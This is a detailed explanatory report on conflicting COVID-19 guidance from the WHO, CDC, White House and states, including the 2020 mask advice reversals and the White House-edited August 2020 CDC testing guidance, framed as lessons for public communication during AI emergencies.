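# Conflicting public guidance during COVID-19 and its lessons for AI emergencies

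## Who gave COVID-19 advice and how it could conflict

COVID-19, the disease caused by the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2, came to the world's notice on December 31, 2019, when China reported a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, declared an international emergency on January 30, 2020. The United States declared its own a day later, and it lasted until May 11, 2023. During those three years, people needed to know whether to wear a mask, when to take a test, how long to stay home after a positive one, and whether shops and schools should open. International, federal, state and local officials gave advice on these questions, as did associations of doctors. Their advice often differed, and some of it differed from what the same officials had said a few months earlier.

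The same problem exists in public communication about artificial intelligence (AI). In 2026, the companies that train advanced AI models and several government bodies had to explain the same incidents and sudden advances to the public, with no single speaker in charge. Much of what they tell people is information or voluntary advice, so its effect depends, as it did in the pandemic, on whether people understand, believe and follow it.

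### Recommendations and orders

Most official advice on COVID-19 was a recommendation, which nobody is legally required to follow. An order is legally binding and usually comes from a governor, a mayor or a health officer, and people who break one can face a fine. The same measure could be a recommendation in one place and an order in another. By March 30, 2020, at least 23 states had adopted or announced statewide stay-at-home orders, while two had issued stay-at-home guidance, according to the National Governors Association's *Scope of Federal Authority to Alter State Responses to COVID-19* (2020), a legal memo to governors' offices.

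Air travelers saw the difference between an order and a recommendation within a week in April 2022. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, had ordered masks on public transportation in February 2021. On April 18, 2022, a federal judge in Florida struck the order down. The agency had defended it as a "sanitation" measure, but the judge held that sanitation meant cleaning property, not people, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Health Freedom Defense Fund, Inc., et al. v. Biden, et al* (2022). Airport security officials stopped requiring masks the same day, Schlangenstein (2022) reported. The CDC's view of masks on planes had not changed, and two days later it recommended that travelers keep wearing them, but it could no longer require them to.

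### What each body could do

The WHO could not order anyone to follow its advice. In an emergency, its Director-General issues "temporary recommendations" to governments under the International Health Regulations. The Regulations bind every member state that has not objected in time, but they define these recommendations as "non-binding advice", as quoted by PAHO (2023), the WHO's regional office for the Americas. The American Society of International Law's *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)* adds that governments can still use such advice as a benchmark for their own measures.

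Countries did not have to follow the WHO's advice, and on travel they mostly didn't. The WHO at first advised against any travel or trade restrictions, but on January 31, 2020, the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China. *An analysis of WHO's Temporary Recommendations on international travel and trade measures* (2023) found that nearly every country went on to use travel measures of some kind. The International Health Regulations let a country add its own health measures if they meet the conditions in Article 43 (Taylor and Yamin, 2020).

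The CDC also worked mainly by recommendation. *Scope of CDC Authority Under Section 361* (Shen, 2021), a legal analysis for the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress, describes federal help in the first year as largely guidance, technical assistance and money for the states. But the CDC also had some power to issue orders. Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act of 1944 lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services make regulations "necessary" to stop communicable diseases from entering the country or crossing state lines, and the Secretary has delegated that power to the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An individual who breaks such a regulation risks a year in jail and a fine of up to $100,000, or more if someone dies. These regulations override any state law that conflicts with them.

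The scope of the power depends on one sentence in the statute, which follows the general grant and lists examples (inspection, fumigation, disinfection, sanitation, pest extermination, the destruction of infected animals and articles) and then adds "and other measures". In April 2021, Shen thought two readings were plausible. The section could cover only the steps needed to enforce a quarantine, or it could cover most evidence-based health measures, perhaps including masks.

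Four months later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021) adopted a reading much closer to the narrow one. The CDC had forbidden landlords to evict many tenants, arguing that people who lose their homes move in with others and carry the virus across state lines. The majority found that connection too indirect. It reasoned that the listed measures all directly target the disease, and that since 1944 federal agencies had generally used the section to quarantine infected people or to ban the sale of animals that carry disease, such as small turtles with salmonella. Justice Breyer dissented with two colleagues. He cited a drafter of the 1944 law, who had testified that the list was meant to authorize certain steps expressly, and noted that health officials were already stopping landlords from removing influenza patients in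 1920.

Courts have not settled whether the CDC may order masks. An appeals court threw out the Florida judge's ruling as moot because the mask order would have expired with the federal emergency anyway, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *The CDC Transportation Mask Mandate and Mootness* (2023).

Even an undisputed CDC order would have had few people to enforce it, because the agency has no officers of its own. Shen (2020), in *Could the President or Congress Enact a Nationwide Mask Mandate?*, noted that customs and Coast Guard officers may help, but in practice only at ports of entry. Shen also noted that in the handful of cases where the CDC had isolated a patient, it typically withdrew its order after 72 hours, once a local health authority had agreed to take over.

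The FDA decides which tests, drugs and vaccines companies may sell, and companies must follow its decisions. In December 2020 it authorized the first COVID-19 vaccines under an emergency procedure. Its decisions affected which products people could get more than what officials asked people to do.

President Trump created the White House Coronavirus Task Force on January 29, 2020, to coordinate the federal response. Health Secretary Alex Azar chaired it at first, and Vice President Mike Pence took over on February 26. The Task Force had no statute of its own to enforce. Its influence came from televised briefings, which ran daily from mid-March until late April and often lasted two hours, and from its review of everything federal agencies did about the virus. In the fall of 2020, the CDC wanted to keep cruise ships in port until February 2021, but the Task Force chose October 31 instead. Two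 unnamed federal health officials told The New York Times that it also rejected a draft CDC order requiring masks on all public transportation, saying that state and local governments should decide. The CDC issued its transportation order only after a new president took office.

### Why the states hold most of the power

The Constitution lists the federal government's powers, and a general power over public health is not among them. The Tenth Amendment reserves the remaining powers to the states, including the police power, which is the authority to make rules for public health, safety and morals. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905) that states may use this power to impose quarantines. Federal health orders must rest on other powers, chiefly the power over foreign and interstate commerce, which is why section 361 concerns diseases that cross a border.

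The federal government also cannot force states to enact a federal program or require their officers to run one, as the Supreme Court held in *New York v. United States* (1992) and *Printz v. United States* (1997). It can attach conditions to federal money, within limits described in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Authority to Lift or Modify State and Local COVID-19 “Stay-at-Home” Orders* (2020). Congress could withhold 5 percent of highway funds from states that would not raise the drinking age, but it could not threaten states that refused to expand Medicaid with the loss of all their Medicaid money, which made up over a tenth of their budgets.

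On April 13, 2020, President Trump said his authority over stay-at-home orders "is total", according to Law360's *Trump Likely Doesn't Have Power To Reopen Businesses*. Most lawyers who had looked into the question disagreed. The National Governors Association had already advised that no recognized constitutional or statutory power let a president override a state health order. The Congressional Research Service reached much the same view in May, though it thought he might be able to reopen particular industries under the Defense Production Act, a law on production for national defense. It also thought Congress could probably pass a law giving businesses a right to open. Within days of his claim, Trump released a reopening plan that left the decisions to governors.

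Governors therefore issued most of the orders that shaped daily life, from business closures to mask requirements. Cities, counties and local health officers could issue orders too, but their authority comes from state law and differs from state to state. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal and State Quarantine and Isolation Authority* (2014) found quarantine statutes between 40 and 100 years old. It cites Louisiana, where the state health officer needs a judge's approval to confine a patient in an institution. Because local powers come from the state, a governor can often take them back. In the summer of 2020, Shen noted, Georgia's governor suspended the broader mask orders of at least 15 localities while the CDC was calling on everyone to wear a mask in public.

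Professional bodies, such as the American Academy of Pediatrics, could make recommendations but could not require the public, schools or clinics to follow them. Their members included doctors who talked directly to patients and parents, and the bodies were independent of the agencies whose advice they could endorse or dispute.

### Four kinds of conflict

With this many speakers, people could run into "mixed messages" for quite different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

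Advice conflicts, in the strict sense, when two or more bodies give different answers to the same question at the same time. From early April to early June 2020, for example, the CDC recommended cloth face coverings in public while the WHO did not recommend masks for healthy people in the community. Neither body has authority over the other, so nobody could settle the disagreement by ordering either one to change its advice.

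Sometimes a body changes its own advice, as the CDC did in December 2021 when it cut the isolation it recommended for many infected people from ten days to five. The body can be right both times if the evidence or the virus has changed in between. The change can also create conflict with others, because states, schools and employers that adopted the old advice need time to catch up, and some decide not to.

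Officials may also contradict the agency they supervise. In July 2020 President Trump wrote on Twitter that he disagreed with the CDC's guidelines for opening schools, which he called "very tough & expensive". The WHO and the CDC can disagree as two groups of experts, but a president has power over the agency he is criticizing. If the agency then revises its advice, the public cannot easily tell whether new evidence or pressure caused the change.

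Some advice looks contradictory but answers different questions or addresses different audiences. In the winter of 2020–21, the FDA authorized vaccines on evidence that they protected recipients against symptoms. Health officials told vaccinated people to keep wearing masks because, as Shen explains, data on whether they could still pass on the virus were still coming in. Both positions were sound, though newly vaccinated people could reasonably wonder how much the vaccine had helped. Legal and medical questions also get confused. When Georgia's governor suspended local mask orders, he was deciding whether the law should require masks, while the CDC was advising on whether people should wear them. Residents of those towns had to make sense of a local order, its suspension and a federal recommendation.

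### Understanding, trust and compliance

Researchers who study the effects of conflicting advice measure three outcomes that arguments about the pandemic often confuse. Understanding is whether people can correctly state the current advice and whom it covers. Trust is people's belief, as stated in surveys, that a source is competent and truthful. Compliance is whether people follow the advice, measured by self-reports or observation.

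Understanding, trust and compliance can change separately. A person may fully trust the CDC and still lose track of how many days to isolate after the second revision. Another may think the agency incompetent but wear a mask on the bus because an order requires it, a relative is ill, or they trust their family doctor's advice more. Compliance can drop while trust holds steady if following the advice becomes too expensive. Business closures cost people income, as Shen observed, and a worker without paid leave may believe the guidance and still go to work with a cough.

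Compliance and trust are also hard to measure. People tend to overreport their compliance. Trust in one source of advice reveals little about trust in another, so a poll that shows confidence in the CDC falling doesn't show whether people turned to their governor, their doctor or nobody. Compliance is also relative to specific advice, so when a health body changes its recommendation, someone whose habits stay the same can become non-compliant overnight. In May 2020, a healthy shopper in a cloth mask was following the CDC's advice but not the WHO's, so a compliance figure from that month means little unless the researcher specifies whose advice it refers to.

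## Face masks in 2020: how agencies reached different advice months apart

Until April 3, 2020, the WHO and the CDC both advised that healthy people did not need masks. By then, some Asian governments had been encouraging masks for weeks, and the Czech Republic had been requiring them for two weeks. The CDC changed its advice that day, England's government followed in May, and the WHO did so in June. All of them had access to the same published research, much of it about influenza.

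### What each body advised, January to July

WHO's *Advice on the use of masks the community* (2020), dated January 29, told people without respiratory symptoms that they did not need a medical mask, because WHO had no evidence that one would protect them. It accepted that people in some countries might wear masks out of local habit, but advised against cloth masks "under any circumstance". WHO reissued the guidance on March 19 as *Advice on the use of masks in the community* (2020).

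The CDC gave Americans the same answer. Its *Frequently Asked Questions and Answers*, last reviewed on February 8, recommended masks for sick people, their carers and health workers, but not for other people who were well.

Surgeon General Jerome Adams, the federal government's chief public spokesman on health, was much blunter. On February 29 he tweeted "STOP BUYING MASKS!" and said that masks were "NOT effective" in keeping the public from catching the virus, and that everyone would be at risk if health workers could not get them. Stores across the country had run out, according to CNN's *US Surgeon General Wants Americans To Stop Buying Face Masks*. The same day, Vice President Pence said the average American did not need to buy a mask, according to AccuWeather's *CDC reverses stance on whether Americans should wear face masks*.

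People in much of East Asia already treated masks as an ordinary precaution, and the SARS outbreak of 2003 had strengthened the habit. Early in the outbreak, Hong Kong's health authorities advised healthy people to wear surgical masks on public transport and in crowded places. Taiwan banned mask exports in January and began rationing masks on February 6, allowing each resident to buy a fixed number a week. South Korea introduced a similar ration in March. But Singapore's government discouraged healthy people from wearing masks until April 3, the same day the CDC changed its advice, and then required masks outside the home from April 14.

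Most European countries had no habit of wearing masks in public, but the Czech Republic ordered everyone to cover their nose and mouth outside the home from March 19. A scarf or home-sewn mask was enough. Austria required masks in supermarkets from April 6. Germany's federal and state leaders urged people on April 15 to wear masks in shops and on public transport, and by the end of the month all sixteen states had made them mandatory. In the UK, the government's scientific advisers concluded on April 21 that the evidence on balance supported cloth masks in enclosed spaces, but the government did not recommend them in England until May 11.

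The WHO changed its position on June 5, when its *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19* (2020) recommended that governments encourage masks in settings such as shops, workplaces and buses in areas where the virus was spreading widely.

| Date (2020) | Body | Advice to healthy members of the public | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 29 | WHO | No mask needed; never use cloth | Recommendation |
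| February 8 | CDC | No mask | Recommendation |
| February 29 | Surgeon General | Stop buying masks | Recommendation |
| March 19 | Czech Republic | Cover nose and mouth outside the home | Order |
| April 3 | CDC and Surgeon General | Cloth covering where keeping a distance is hard | Recommendation |
| April 3 | Singapore | Government stops discouraging masks | Recommendation |
| April 6 | Austria | Mask in supermarkets | Order |
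| April 14 | Singapore | Mask outside the home | Order |
| April 15 | Germany | Mask in shops and on public transport | Recommendation; state orders by the end of April |
| May 11 | UK, for England | Face covering in enclosed spaces where keeping a distance is hard | Recommendation |
| June 5 | WHO | Fabric mask in many public settings where the virus is spreading | Recommendation to governments |
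| June 15 | UK, for England | Face covering on public transport | Order |
| July 24 | UK, for England | Face covering in shops | Order |

The WHO and the CDC still did not fully agree after June. Where people could not keep their distance, the WHO suggested medical masks for anyone aged 60 or over and for people with conditions such as diabetes. The CDC had asked the whole public to leave surgical masks to health workers. A 65-year-old American on a crowded bus could therefore find conflicting official advice on which mask to wear.

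### Why similar evidence led to different advice

Much of the disagreement came from how much proof each body wanted. Before 2020, researchers had run ten randomized trials of masks in the community, mostly against influenza. A review of them, which a CDC journal published in February 2020, found no evidence that surgical masks reduced laboratory-confirmed cases, according to Quillette's *Masking Uncertainty in Public Health*, an opinion essay highly critical of the agency. An agency that wants proof of benefit will not recommend masks on that evidence, but a government that considers whether masks might help, and what it loses if they don't, can decide to require them.

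The WHO changed its position in June 2020 and recommended masks, while acknowledging in the same guidance that it still had no direct evidence, from studies of COVID-19 among healthy people in the community, that universal masking worked. It cited observational studies from several countries, people's preferences, the difficulty of keeping a distance, and research on people who spread the virus before they felt ill.

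That last point changed the purpose of masks. In its weekly key messages of March 1, the CDC (2020) noted that with most respiratory viruses, people are thought to be most contagious when they are sickest. If that held for the new virus, it made sense for only the sick to wear masks. If people could spread it while feeling well, nobody could tell who should wear a mask, so everyone would need to, mainly to protect others. Epidemiologists call this source control. Evidence that masks do little for the wearer doesn't show whether they work as source control.

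Early reports of spread by people without symptoms were hard to interpret. The best-known one, from Germany, appeared at the end of January and described a traveler from China who had infected a colleague without having symptoms herself. German health officials later learned that she had felt mildly ill. By April the evidence was stronger. The CDC's *Recommendation Regarding the Use of Cloth Face Coverings* cited seven studies, including one of a nursing home in King County, Washington, and one of clusters in Singapore. Five of the seven were out by mid-March, which supports the argument by Larry Gostin, a professor of public health law, that the CDC could have changed its advice sooner. However, the nursing home and Singapore reports came out only in the week before the change.

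The WHO read this research more cautiously. In June it estimated that 16 percent of infected people never develop symptoms, and it thought them much less likely to infect others. In one Chinese study, 9 of 63 such people had passed the virus on. In another study, none of the 91 contacts of nine people without symptoms had caught it. The WHO still concluded that most spread came from people with symptoms. Both agencies came to agree that people without symptoms could spread the virus, but the CDC acted on this two months earlier.

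Fear of shortages was a reason not to recommend masks. In January the WHO warned that needless mask wearing would add to costs, make supplies harder to buy, and give people a false sense of security. Taiwan and South Korea were short of masks too, but they rationed them instead of telling healthy people not to wear them. Cloth masks were another way to avoid shortages, since they didn't compete with hospital supplies. The WHO did not recommend them for the public until June. It had some reason for this, since by its own figures cloth fabrics and masks filtered anywhere from 0.7 to 60 percent of particles.

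A custom of wearing masks helps to explain why Hong Kong moved early, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient for a fast response. Czechs had no such custom, yet they sewed their own masks within days. Singapore, where many people had worn masks during SARS, followed the WHO's advice until April.

### Did officials mislead the public to protect supplies?

Many Americans came to believe that officials knew masks worked and denied it to save masks for hospitals. But officials were open about their worry over supplies. Adams gave the shortage as a reason in the same message in which he called masks ineffective. Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease specialist, also mentioned the shortage when he told *60 Minutes* on March 8 that people had no reason to walk around with a mask. The accusation can therefore only be that these officials said masks didn't help the public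 while believing that they did.

The best evidence that officials misled the public about masks is that they claimed more than they knew. Trials had failed to find that masks protect against influenza, which isn't proof that they do nothing against a different virus. On March 2, 2020, Surgeon General Jerome Adams went further and said that people without medical training could raise their risk by wearing a mask, because they would touch their faces more, according to Snopes' *Did the US Surgeon General Recommend the Public Not Wear Masks?* (2020). The advice also seemed contradictory, since listeners could reasonably wonder why nurses needed masks if masks didn't work. In a June 2020 interview, Anthony Fauci attributed the early advice to the shortage of masks for health workers, which many people took as an admission that the public had been misled.

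On the other hand, the advice came before the rush to buy masks. The CDC's February 8 answer applied to respiratory viruses in general, and it matched the WHO's position and the trials. Fauci gave the same advice privately in an early February 2020 email, which became public the following year. He told a former health secretary that drugstore masks did little to keep the virus out and that she didn't need one for her trip. Also, unlike shoppers, nurses spend hours close to sick patients, and surgical masks protect them from splashes of bodily fluids, as the Quillette essay points out.

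In February Adams claimed that masks would not stop the wearer from *catching* the virus. In April he recommended cloth masks to stop infected people from *spreading* it. Those claims are compatible, but he didn't explain the distinction at the time, and few people who heard "NOT effective" would have drawn it themselves.

I would not call this a deliberate lie on the evidence available, and the February email is hard to reconcile with one. But officials did present a lack of evidence as evidence that masks didn't work, at a time when they had another reason to want people to stop buying them. The Quillette essay makes a similar complaint about the reversal in April, which officials also announced with more confidence than the research justified. The essay overstates its case in places. It claims that Adams and his colleagues never cited research to the public, but in a March 31 interview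 Adams cited a 2015 study of how often medical students touch their faces. He also acknowledged in the interview that the advice on cotton masks might change.

### April 3, 2020

On April 1 Adams said on television that officials had asked the CDC to look again at whether masks could stop people from infecting others. Two days later the CDC recommended cloth face coverings in places such as grocery stores and pharmacies, especially where the virus was spreading widely. It also asked people to stay six feet apart and to leave surgical masks and N95 respirators for health workers.

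President Trump announced the advice at that evening's Task Force briefing. According to the White House transcript, he explained that people without symptoms were spreading the virus more than experts had understood. He stressed that "it's voluntary; you don't have to do it". The Washington Times (2020) quoted him as saying, "I'm not going to do it." When a reporter asked about this, he said he couldn't see himself wearing a mask in the Oval Office while greeting heads of state.

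The President was right that the recommendation was voluntary, and the CDC had used the same word. But viewers saw him announce it and decline to follow it within a few minutes. At the same briefing, Adams said that both the CDC and the Task Force recommended cloth coverings, and he appeared in a CDC video that showed how to make a mask at home. Mask wearing later differed sharply by party.

### What the recommendation did to mask wearing

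Researchers at Yale and George Mason universities happened to be running a national survey that weekend. They used it as a natural experiment, since the timing of the recommendation, rather than the researchers, determined who answered before it and who answered after. They published the results in *Mask-Wearing Increased After a Government Recommendation* (2020).

The survey ran from April 3 to 7 and had 3,933 respondents, after exclusions, from commercial online panels. Respondents reported which of 27 actions they had taken because of the coronavirus, including wearing a mask in public and buying masks. The researchers compared the 3,485 people who answered on April 3 and 4 with the 448 who answered on April 5 to 7, after news of the recommendation had had at least a full day to spread.

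| Reported action | April 3–4 to April 5–7, raw | After adjustment | 95% confidence interval for the adjusted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wore a mask in public | 48% to 69% | 49% to 61% (+12 points) | 7 to 18 points |
| Bought masks | 43% to 59% | 44% to 51% (+7 points) | 2 to 13 points |

The adjustment accounts for differences between the two groups in income, race, party and region. A second method of balancing the groups gave nearly the same results. Mask wearing also rose significantly more than 18 of the 22 other protective behaviors in the survey, which makes a general rise in caution a less likely explanation. Among people who strongly trusted infectious disease experts, mask wearing rose by 17 points. Trust in President Trump did not affect the size of the increase, so there was no sign in those first days that his remark had cancelled out the advice among his supporters.

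The result has two weaknesses. First, the later group was very different from the earlier one: 84 percent were people of color, up from 29 percent, and only about 70 people in it were white and non-Hispanic. The adjustment cut the raw increase nearly in half, to 12 points, but those 12 points would still include any difference it missed. Second, reported mask wearing did not rise on April 4, the day Google searches for "face mask" peaked. People may have needed time to find or make a mask, or to go out in one, but the researchers couldn't test this.

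The survey relied on people's own reports and did not mention cloth masks, so some respondents may not have counted a scarf or a homemade covering. It also asked whether people had worn a mask at all, not how often, so the 12-point rise suggests that more people had tried a mask, perhaps only once. The study is still decent evidence that a clear national recommendation can change behavior within days, even when the WHO disagrees and the President won't follow it. It can't show how much further mask wearing would have risen if the WHO and the President had supported the recommendation.

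### What the delay cost

The Czech order came 15 days before the CDC's recommendation, 53 days before England's and 78 days before the WHO's. Estimating the effect of those gaps on infections or deaths would require knowing how many more people would have worn masks with earlier advice, how much their masks would have reduced spread, and how widely the virus was circulating at the time.

The survey gives a rough estimate of how many more people an earlier recommendation might have persuaded to wear masks. Twelve points of the US adult population is about 30 million people. However, nearly half of respondents had already worn a mask before the CDC's advice could have had much effect. An earlier recommendation might also have persuaded fewer people, because the threat seemed remote in February. The CDC counted 22 cases within the United States on February 29, although it had tested so few people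 that the true number was certainly higher.

How much masks reduce spread is harder to determine. A Danish trial found no statistically significant protection for people wearing surgical masks, but it couldn't measure whether masks kept infected wearers from spreading the virus. According to the Quillette essay, a large trial in Bangladesh found no reliable benefit from cloth masks, the kind the CDC recommended, and 12 percent fewer cases with surgical masks. Other researchers have disputed the 12 percent figure.

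Small differences in transmission matter a great deal because infections compound. If the CDC had recommended masks on March 1, there would have been roughly six rounds of infection before April 3, assuming each infected person passes the virus on after about five days. If the extra masks had cut transmission by 2 percent in each round, new infections at the end would have been about 11 percent lower. A 10 percent cut in each round would have made them about 47 percent lower. The available evidence doesn't rule out that cloth masks had no effect, and 47 percent looks optimistic for advice that changed the behavior of 12 people in 100.

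Comparing countries doesn't help much in estimating the effect of late mask advice. Taiwan and South Korea combined masks with early testing and contact tracing, and Taiwan also closed its borders. The Czech Republic came through the spring with few deaths, relaxed its mask rules in the summer, and by October had one of the worst outbreaks in the world. The effect of the WHO's delay is especially hard to measure because its advice was for governments, and many had already acted without waiting for it.

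The delay also gave opponents of masks earlier official statements to use. In early May 2020 an Ohio state legislator, Nino Vitale, shared an article based on Adams's February and March remarks, and more than 700 people reshared it. By then Adams had been recommending cloth masks for a month.

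## Testing advice: how political officials altered an agency's guidance

The CDC wrote its early mask advice itself. In August 2020 it published testing advice under its own name that officials at the White House and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the CDC's parent department, had helped write. For 25 days, the CDC told people who had been close to an infected person that they might not need a test.

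### Who could get a test in early 2020

At first the CDC restricted testing mostly to sick people who had recently traveled to an affected country or been in contact with a confirmed case. A patient who entered a California hospital on February 19 had no such link and waited four days for a test. The criteria saved scarce tests, but as a result officials mainly found infections they already had reason to suspect. Many of the test kits the CDC produced that month were defective, and by February 27 the country had run fewer than 4,000 tests.

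In the first week of March, the CDC relaxed its testing criteria and let doctors decide whom to test. Vice President Pence acknowledged on March 5 that there weren't enough tests to meet the demand he expected. The next day, on a visit to the CDC, President Trump said that anybody who needed a test could get one. The new criteria roughly allowed this, but there were too few tests. By March 11 the country had still tested fewer than 10,000 people, and the next day Fauci called the shortage "a failing". People whose doctors couldn't find a test knew that the President was wrong, but the change in August was much harder for the public to check.

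### White House control of what the CDC announced

On February 25, 2020, Nancy Messonnier, who ran the CDC's center for respiratory diseases, warned reporters that "disruption to everyday life may be severe". Stocks fell sharply and the President was angry. That afternoon Health Secretary Azar told reporters that the disease was contained in the United States. Starting the next day, federal health agencies needed approval from Vice President Pence's office to answer major news outlets' questions about the virus.

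This account comes from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, which interviewed 19 senior officials and reviewed more than 200,000 pages of documents. Democrats led the panel, as NY1's *House panel accuses Trump officials of repeatedly interfering with CDC during pandemic* (2022) noted, and its reports read like a case against the Trump administration. But much of the evidence consists of emails from 2020 and testimony from people the administration had appointed, including CDC Director Robert Redfield.

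The CDC held 17 telephone briefings for reporters in January and February. They stopped soon afterward, and the Subcommittee found that they did not resume until June 12. In early April, the CDC asked to hold one on its new mask recommendation and the risk of death for infected children. An aide in Pence's office refused because he thought it would duplicate the Task Force's televised briefings. Having one place for announcements is a reasonable way to avoid conflicting advice, but the main speaker at those briefings was the President, who had declined to wear a mask.

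The White House also reviewed the CDC's written guidance. Redfield testified that the CDC usually couldn't publish guidance until the White House Office of Management and Budget approved it. In May, around the time the administration shelved a detailed CDC guide to reopening, the CDC posted advice for churches that the White House had not cleared. The next evening, White House officials had the agency replace it with a version that left out face coverings and virtual services. Jay Butler, who was leading the CDC's response, told his staff that the new version "is not good public health". Redfield had some sympathy with the White House because he thought the CDC should explain how the virus spreads and let congregations work out how to worship safely.

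### Rewriting the August guidance

As of July 17, the CDC recommended a test for everyone who had been in close contact with an infected person. Scott Atlas, a radiologist at the Hoover Institution, a conservative think tank, joined the White House as an adviser at the end of July. He had no background in infectious diseases. He believed the government should protect vulnerable people and let life go on for everyone else, and in an August 3 memo he called mass testing harmful.

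The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *The Atlas Dogma* (2022) traces how the guidance then changed from draft to draft. On August 5, Atlas commented on a marked-up version of the CDC's guidance that had the phrase "You do not necessarily need a test" in three new places, one of them addressed to people with symptoms. The edits also struck out advice that close contacts isolate for 14 days. A draft from August 6 applied the phrase to close contacts. On August 9, the White House staff secretary sent a draft to senior officials, including Jared Kushner, the President's son-in-law and adviser. The Task Force discussed the guidance on August 12 and 20.

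Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House response, described an Oval Office meeting with Atlas in an August 11 email. She listed "Case identification is bad for the President's reelection" as one of his views. She strongly opposed Atlas, so her wording may not be fair to him. But she wrote the email two weeks before the guidance came out, when she had no public failure to explain away.

In the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Excerpts from Transcribed Interview with Dr. Robert Redfield*, Redfield says that Atlas won over most of the Task Force and that Pence wanted its doctors to reach an agreement. Redfield accepted the phrase but added an exception for people whose doctor or health department recommended a test. He thought the exception would defeat the change, since "what doctor was going to tell them not to get tested?" But people who read that they probably don't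 need a test have little reason to ask a doctor.

The CDC published the guidance on August 24. The new testing page told most exposed people without symptoms that they could skip the test, and it no longer told them to stay home. Brett Giroir, the HHS official in charge of testing, told the Subcommittee that his final draft still advised close contacts to isolate for 14 days, and that he didn't know who had removed that advice. The omission made the change considerably worse, because someone who stays home for two weeks after an exposure will infect few people outside the household, tested or not.

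### The administration's explanation

Giroir was the main public defender of the guidance. He called it "a CDC product with lots of editing", with input from himself, Fauci and Birx over about a month, according to Healio's *CDC relaxes COVID-19 testing guidelines for asymptomatic people* (2020). He said the aim was to test more people without symptoms where that was useful and fewer where it wasn't. He also said that "we all signed off on it, the docs" (Good Morning America, 2020). Fauci said he hadn't signed off, and he had been under general anesthesia for throat surgery on August 20, the day the Task Force approved the revisions. Birx later testified that she had opposed the wording in meetings, while Giroir remembered her as neutral until the guidance was published.

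Redfield partly backed up Giroir's account. He testified that Giroir "had the pen" during the drafting but that the CDC decided the final language. He said tests were in short supply, and that some Task Force members may have wanted to save them for vulnerable people rather than reduce testing overall. Two months before the August change, President Trump had told a rally that he had asked his people to slow the testing down. Redfield denied ever being instructed to do so and called it speculative to connect the change with that remark.

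The New York Times reported on September 17 that HHS and White House officials had "dropped" the guidance onto the CDC's website, according to The Daily Beast's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention issues yet another round of guidance*. Giroir replied on Good Morning America the next day, "This was a CDC document". The testimony supports an account between these two, in which the CDC's director agreed to wording he disliked because he had lost an argument at the White House, and hoped that doctors would ignore it.

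Saving tests for the people who need them most is a legitimate policy, and elected officials are entitled to choose it. They could have announced it as their decision and explained why, and the CDC could have published its own view of the risks. Instead, the public received a compromise that looked like the CDC's scientific judgment.

### Three weeks of backlash

The CDC posted the new guidance without an announcement, according to *White House Overrules CDC Experts To Ease Testing Guidelines* (Goldstein and Sun, 2020). The advice was hard to understand because the agency itself estimated that 40 percent of people who tested positive had no symptoms, and contact tracing depends on finding such people before they infect others.

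State and local health leaders wrote to Redfield that the guidance was "inconsistent with the science and the data". New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, said the only plausible reason for it was that the administration wanted fewer tests. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said his state would not adopt it. By the end of August, at least 33 states were still recommending tests for exposed people without symptoms, according to a Reuters count. Patient Care's *Revised CDC Guidance on COVID-19 Testing May Exclude Many* (2020) quoted a statement urging the CDC and HHS to publish the scientific justification for the change.

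On August 27 Redfield softened the advice in a statement. For the next three weeks, people who had been exposed could find different answers from the CDC's director and on its website.

| Date (2020) | Where | Advice to close contacts without symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| July 17 | CDC website | Get a test |
| August 24 | CDC website | "You do not necessarily need a test" unless you are vulnerable, or a doctor or health official recommends one |
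| August 27 | Redfield's statement | Testing "may be considered" |
| September 18 | CDC website | "You need a test", and isolate for 14 days even if it is negative |

Redfield testified that he and Henry Walke, who by then was running the CDC's response, had drafted a correction within about 48 hours. He couldn't explain why it wasn't published until September 18. At a Task Force meeting, Atlas loudly accused Redfield of acting without approval, and Redfield replied that he didn't need it. Giroir supported the correction and thought somebody might want to fire him for it.

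The CDC described the September version as a clarification and justified it by the importance of spread by people without symptoms, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *CDC updates asymptomatic COVID-19 test guidelines* (2020). But it reversed the earlier guidance, and the CDC had already known about such spread in August. The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organization, welcomed the change in O'Reilly's *Why CDC was right to revise coronavirus testing guidelines*.

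### Did fewer people get tested?

Birx told the Subcommittee that the guidance caused a "dramatic decline" in testing in late August and early September, and on September 16 she warned senior officials of a third week of significant declines. Atlas agreed that testing had fallen but was not alarmed. He thought more tests would only force more people into quarantine and make it harder to reopen the country.

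Both sides in the White House accepted that testing had dropped, but it is less clear whether the guidance caused the drop. The timing fits, but infections were also falling after the summer wave, so fewer people had symptoms or a recent exposure, and Labor Day fell in the same period. National testing had also begun to decline earlier in August, before the change. Comparing states that kept recommending tests for all close contacts with states that adopted the CDC's wording would give better evidence. Birx's statements don't include that comparison, and many states never adopted the wording, which would have limited its effect.

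A drop in testing also makes an epidemic look smaller, because officials can only count the infections they find. Paul Alexander, a political appointee in the HHS press office, wrote on August 27 that the change "should lead to even fewer cases". If testing and case counts fall together, officials can't tell from the figures alone how much of the fall in cases is real.

### The airborne page

On September 18, the day it reversed the testing advice, the CDC also changed its page on how the virus spreads. The new text listed aerosols, small particles that can hang in the air, as part of the main route of infection. On September 21, the CDC took the text down and said it had posted a draft by mistake. Butler blamed the agency's own review process. On October 5, the CDC published a more cautious version, in which it acknowledged that the virus sometimes spreads through the air but said that most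 infections came from close contact.

The CDC's explanation is plausible, because the October page kept a weaker form of the same claim, which fits a premature draft better than an attempt to suppress the claim. But the withdrawal came four days after the press had reported that outsiders were putting text on the CDC's website. In both episodes, the public saw the CDC change a page, offer little explanation and then change it again, even though one change followed a fight in the White House and the other was apparently a clerical error.

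### Why states turned to their own advice

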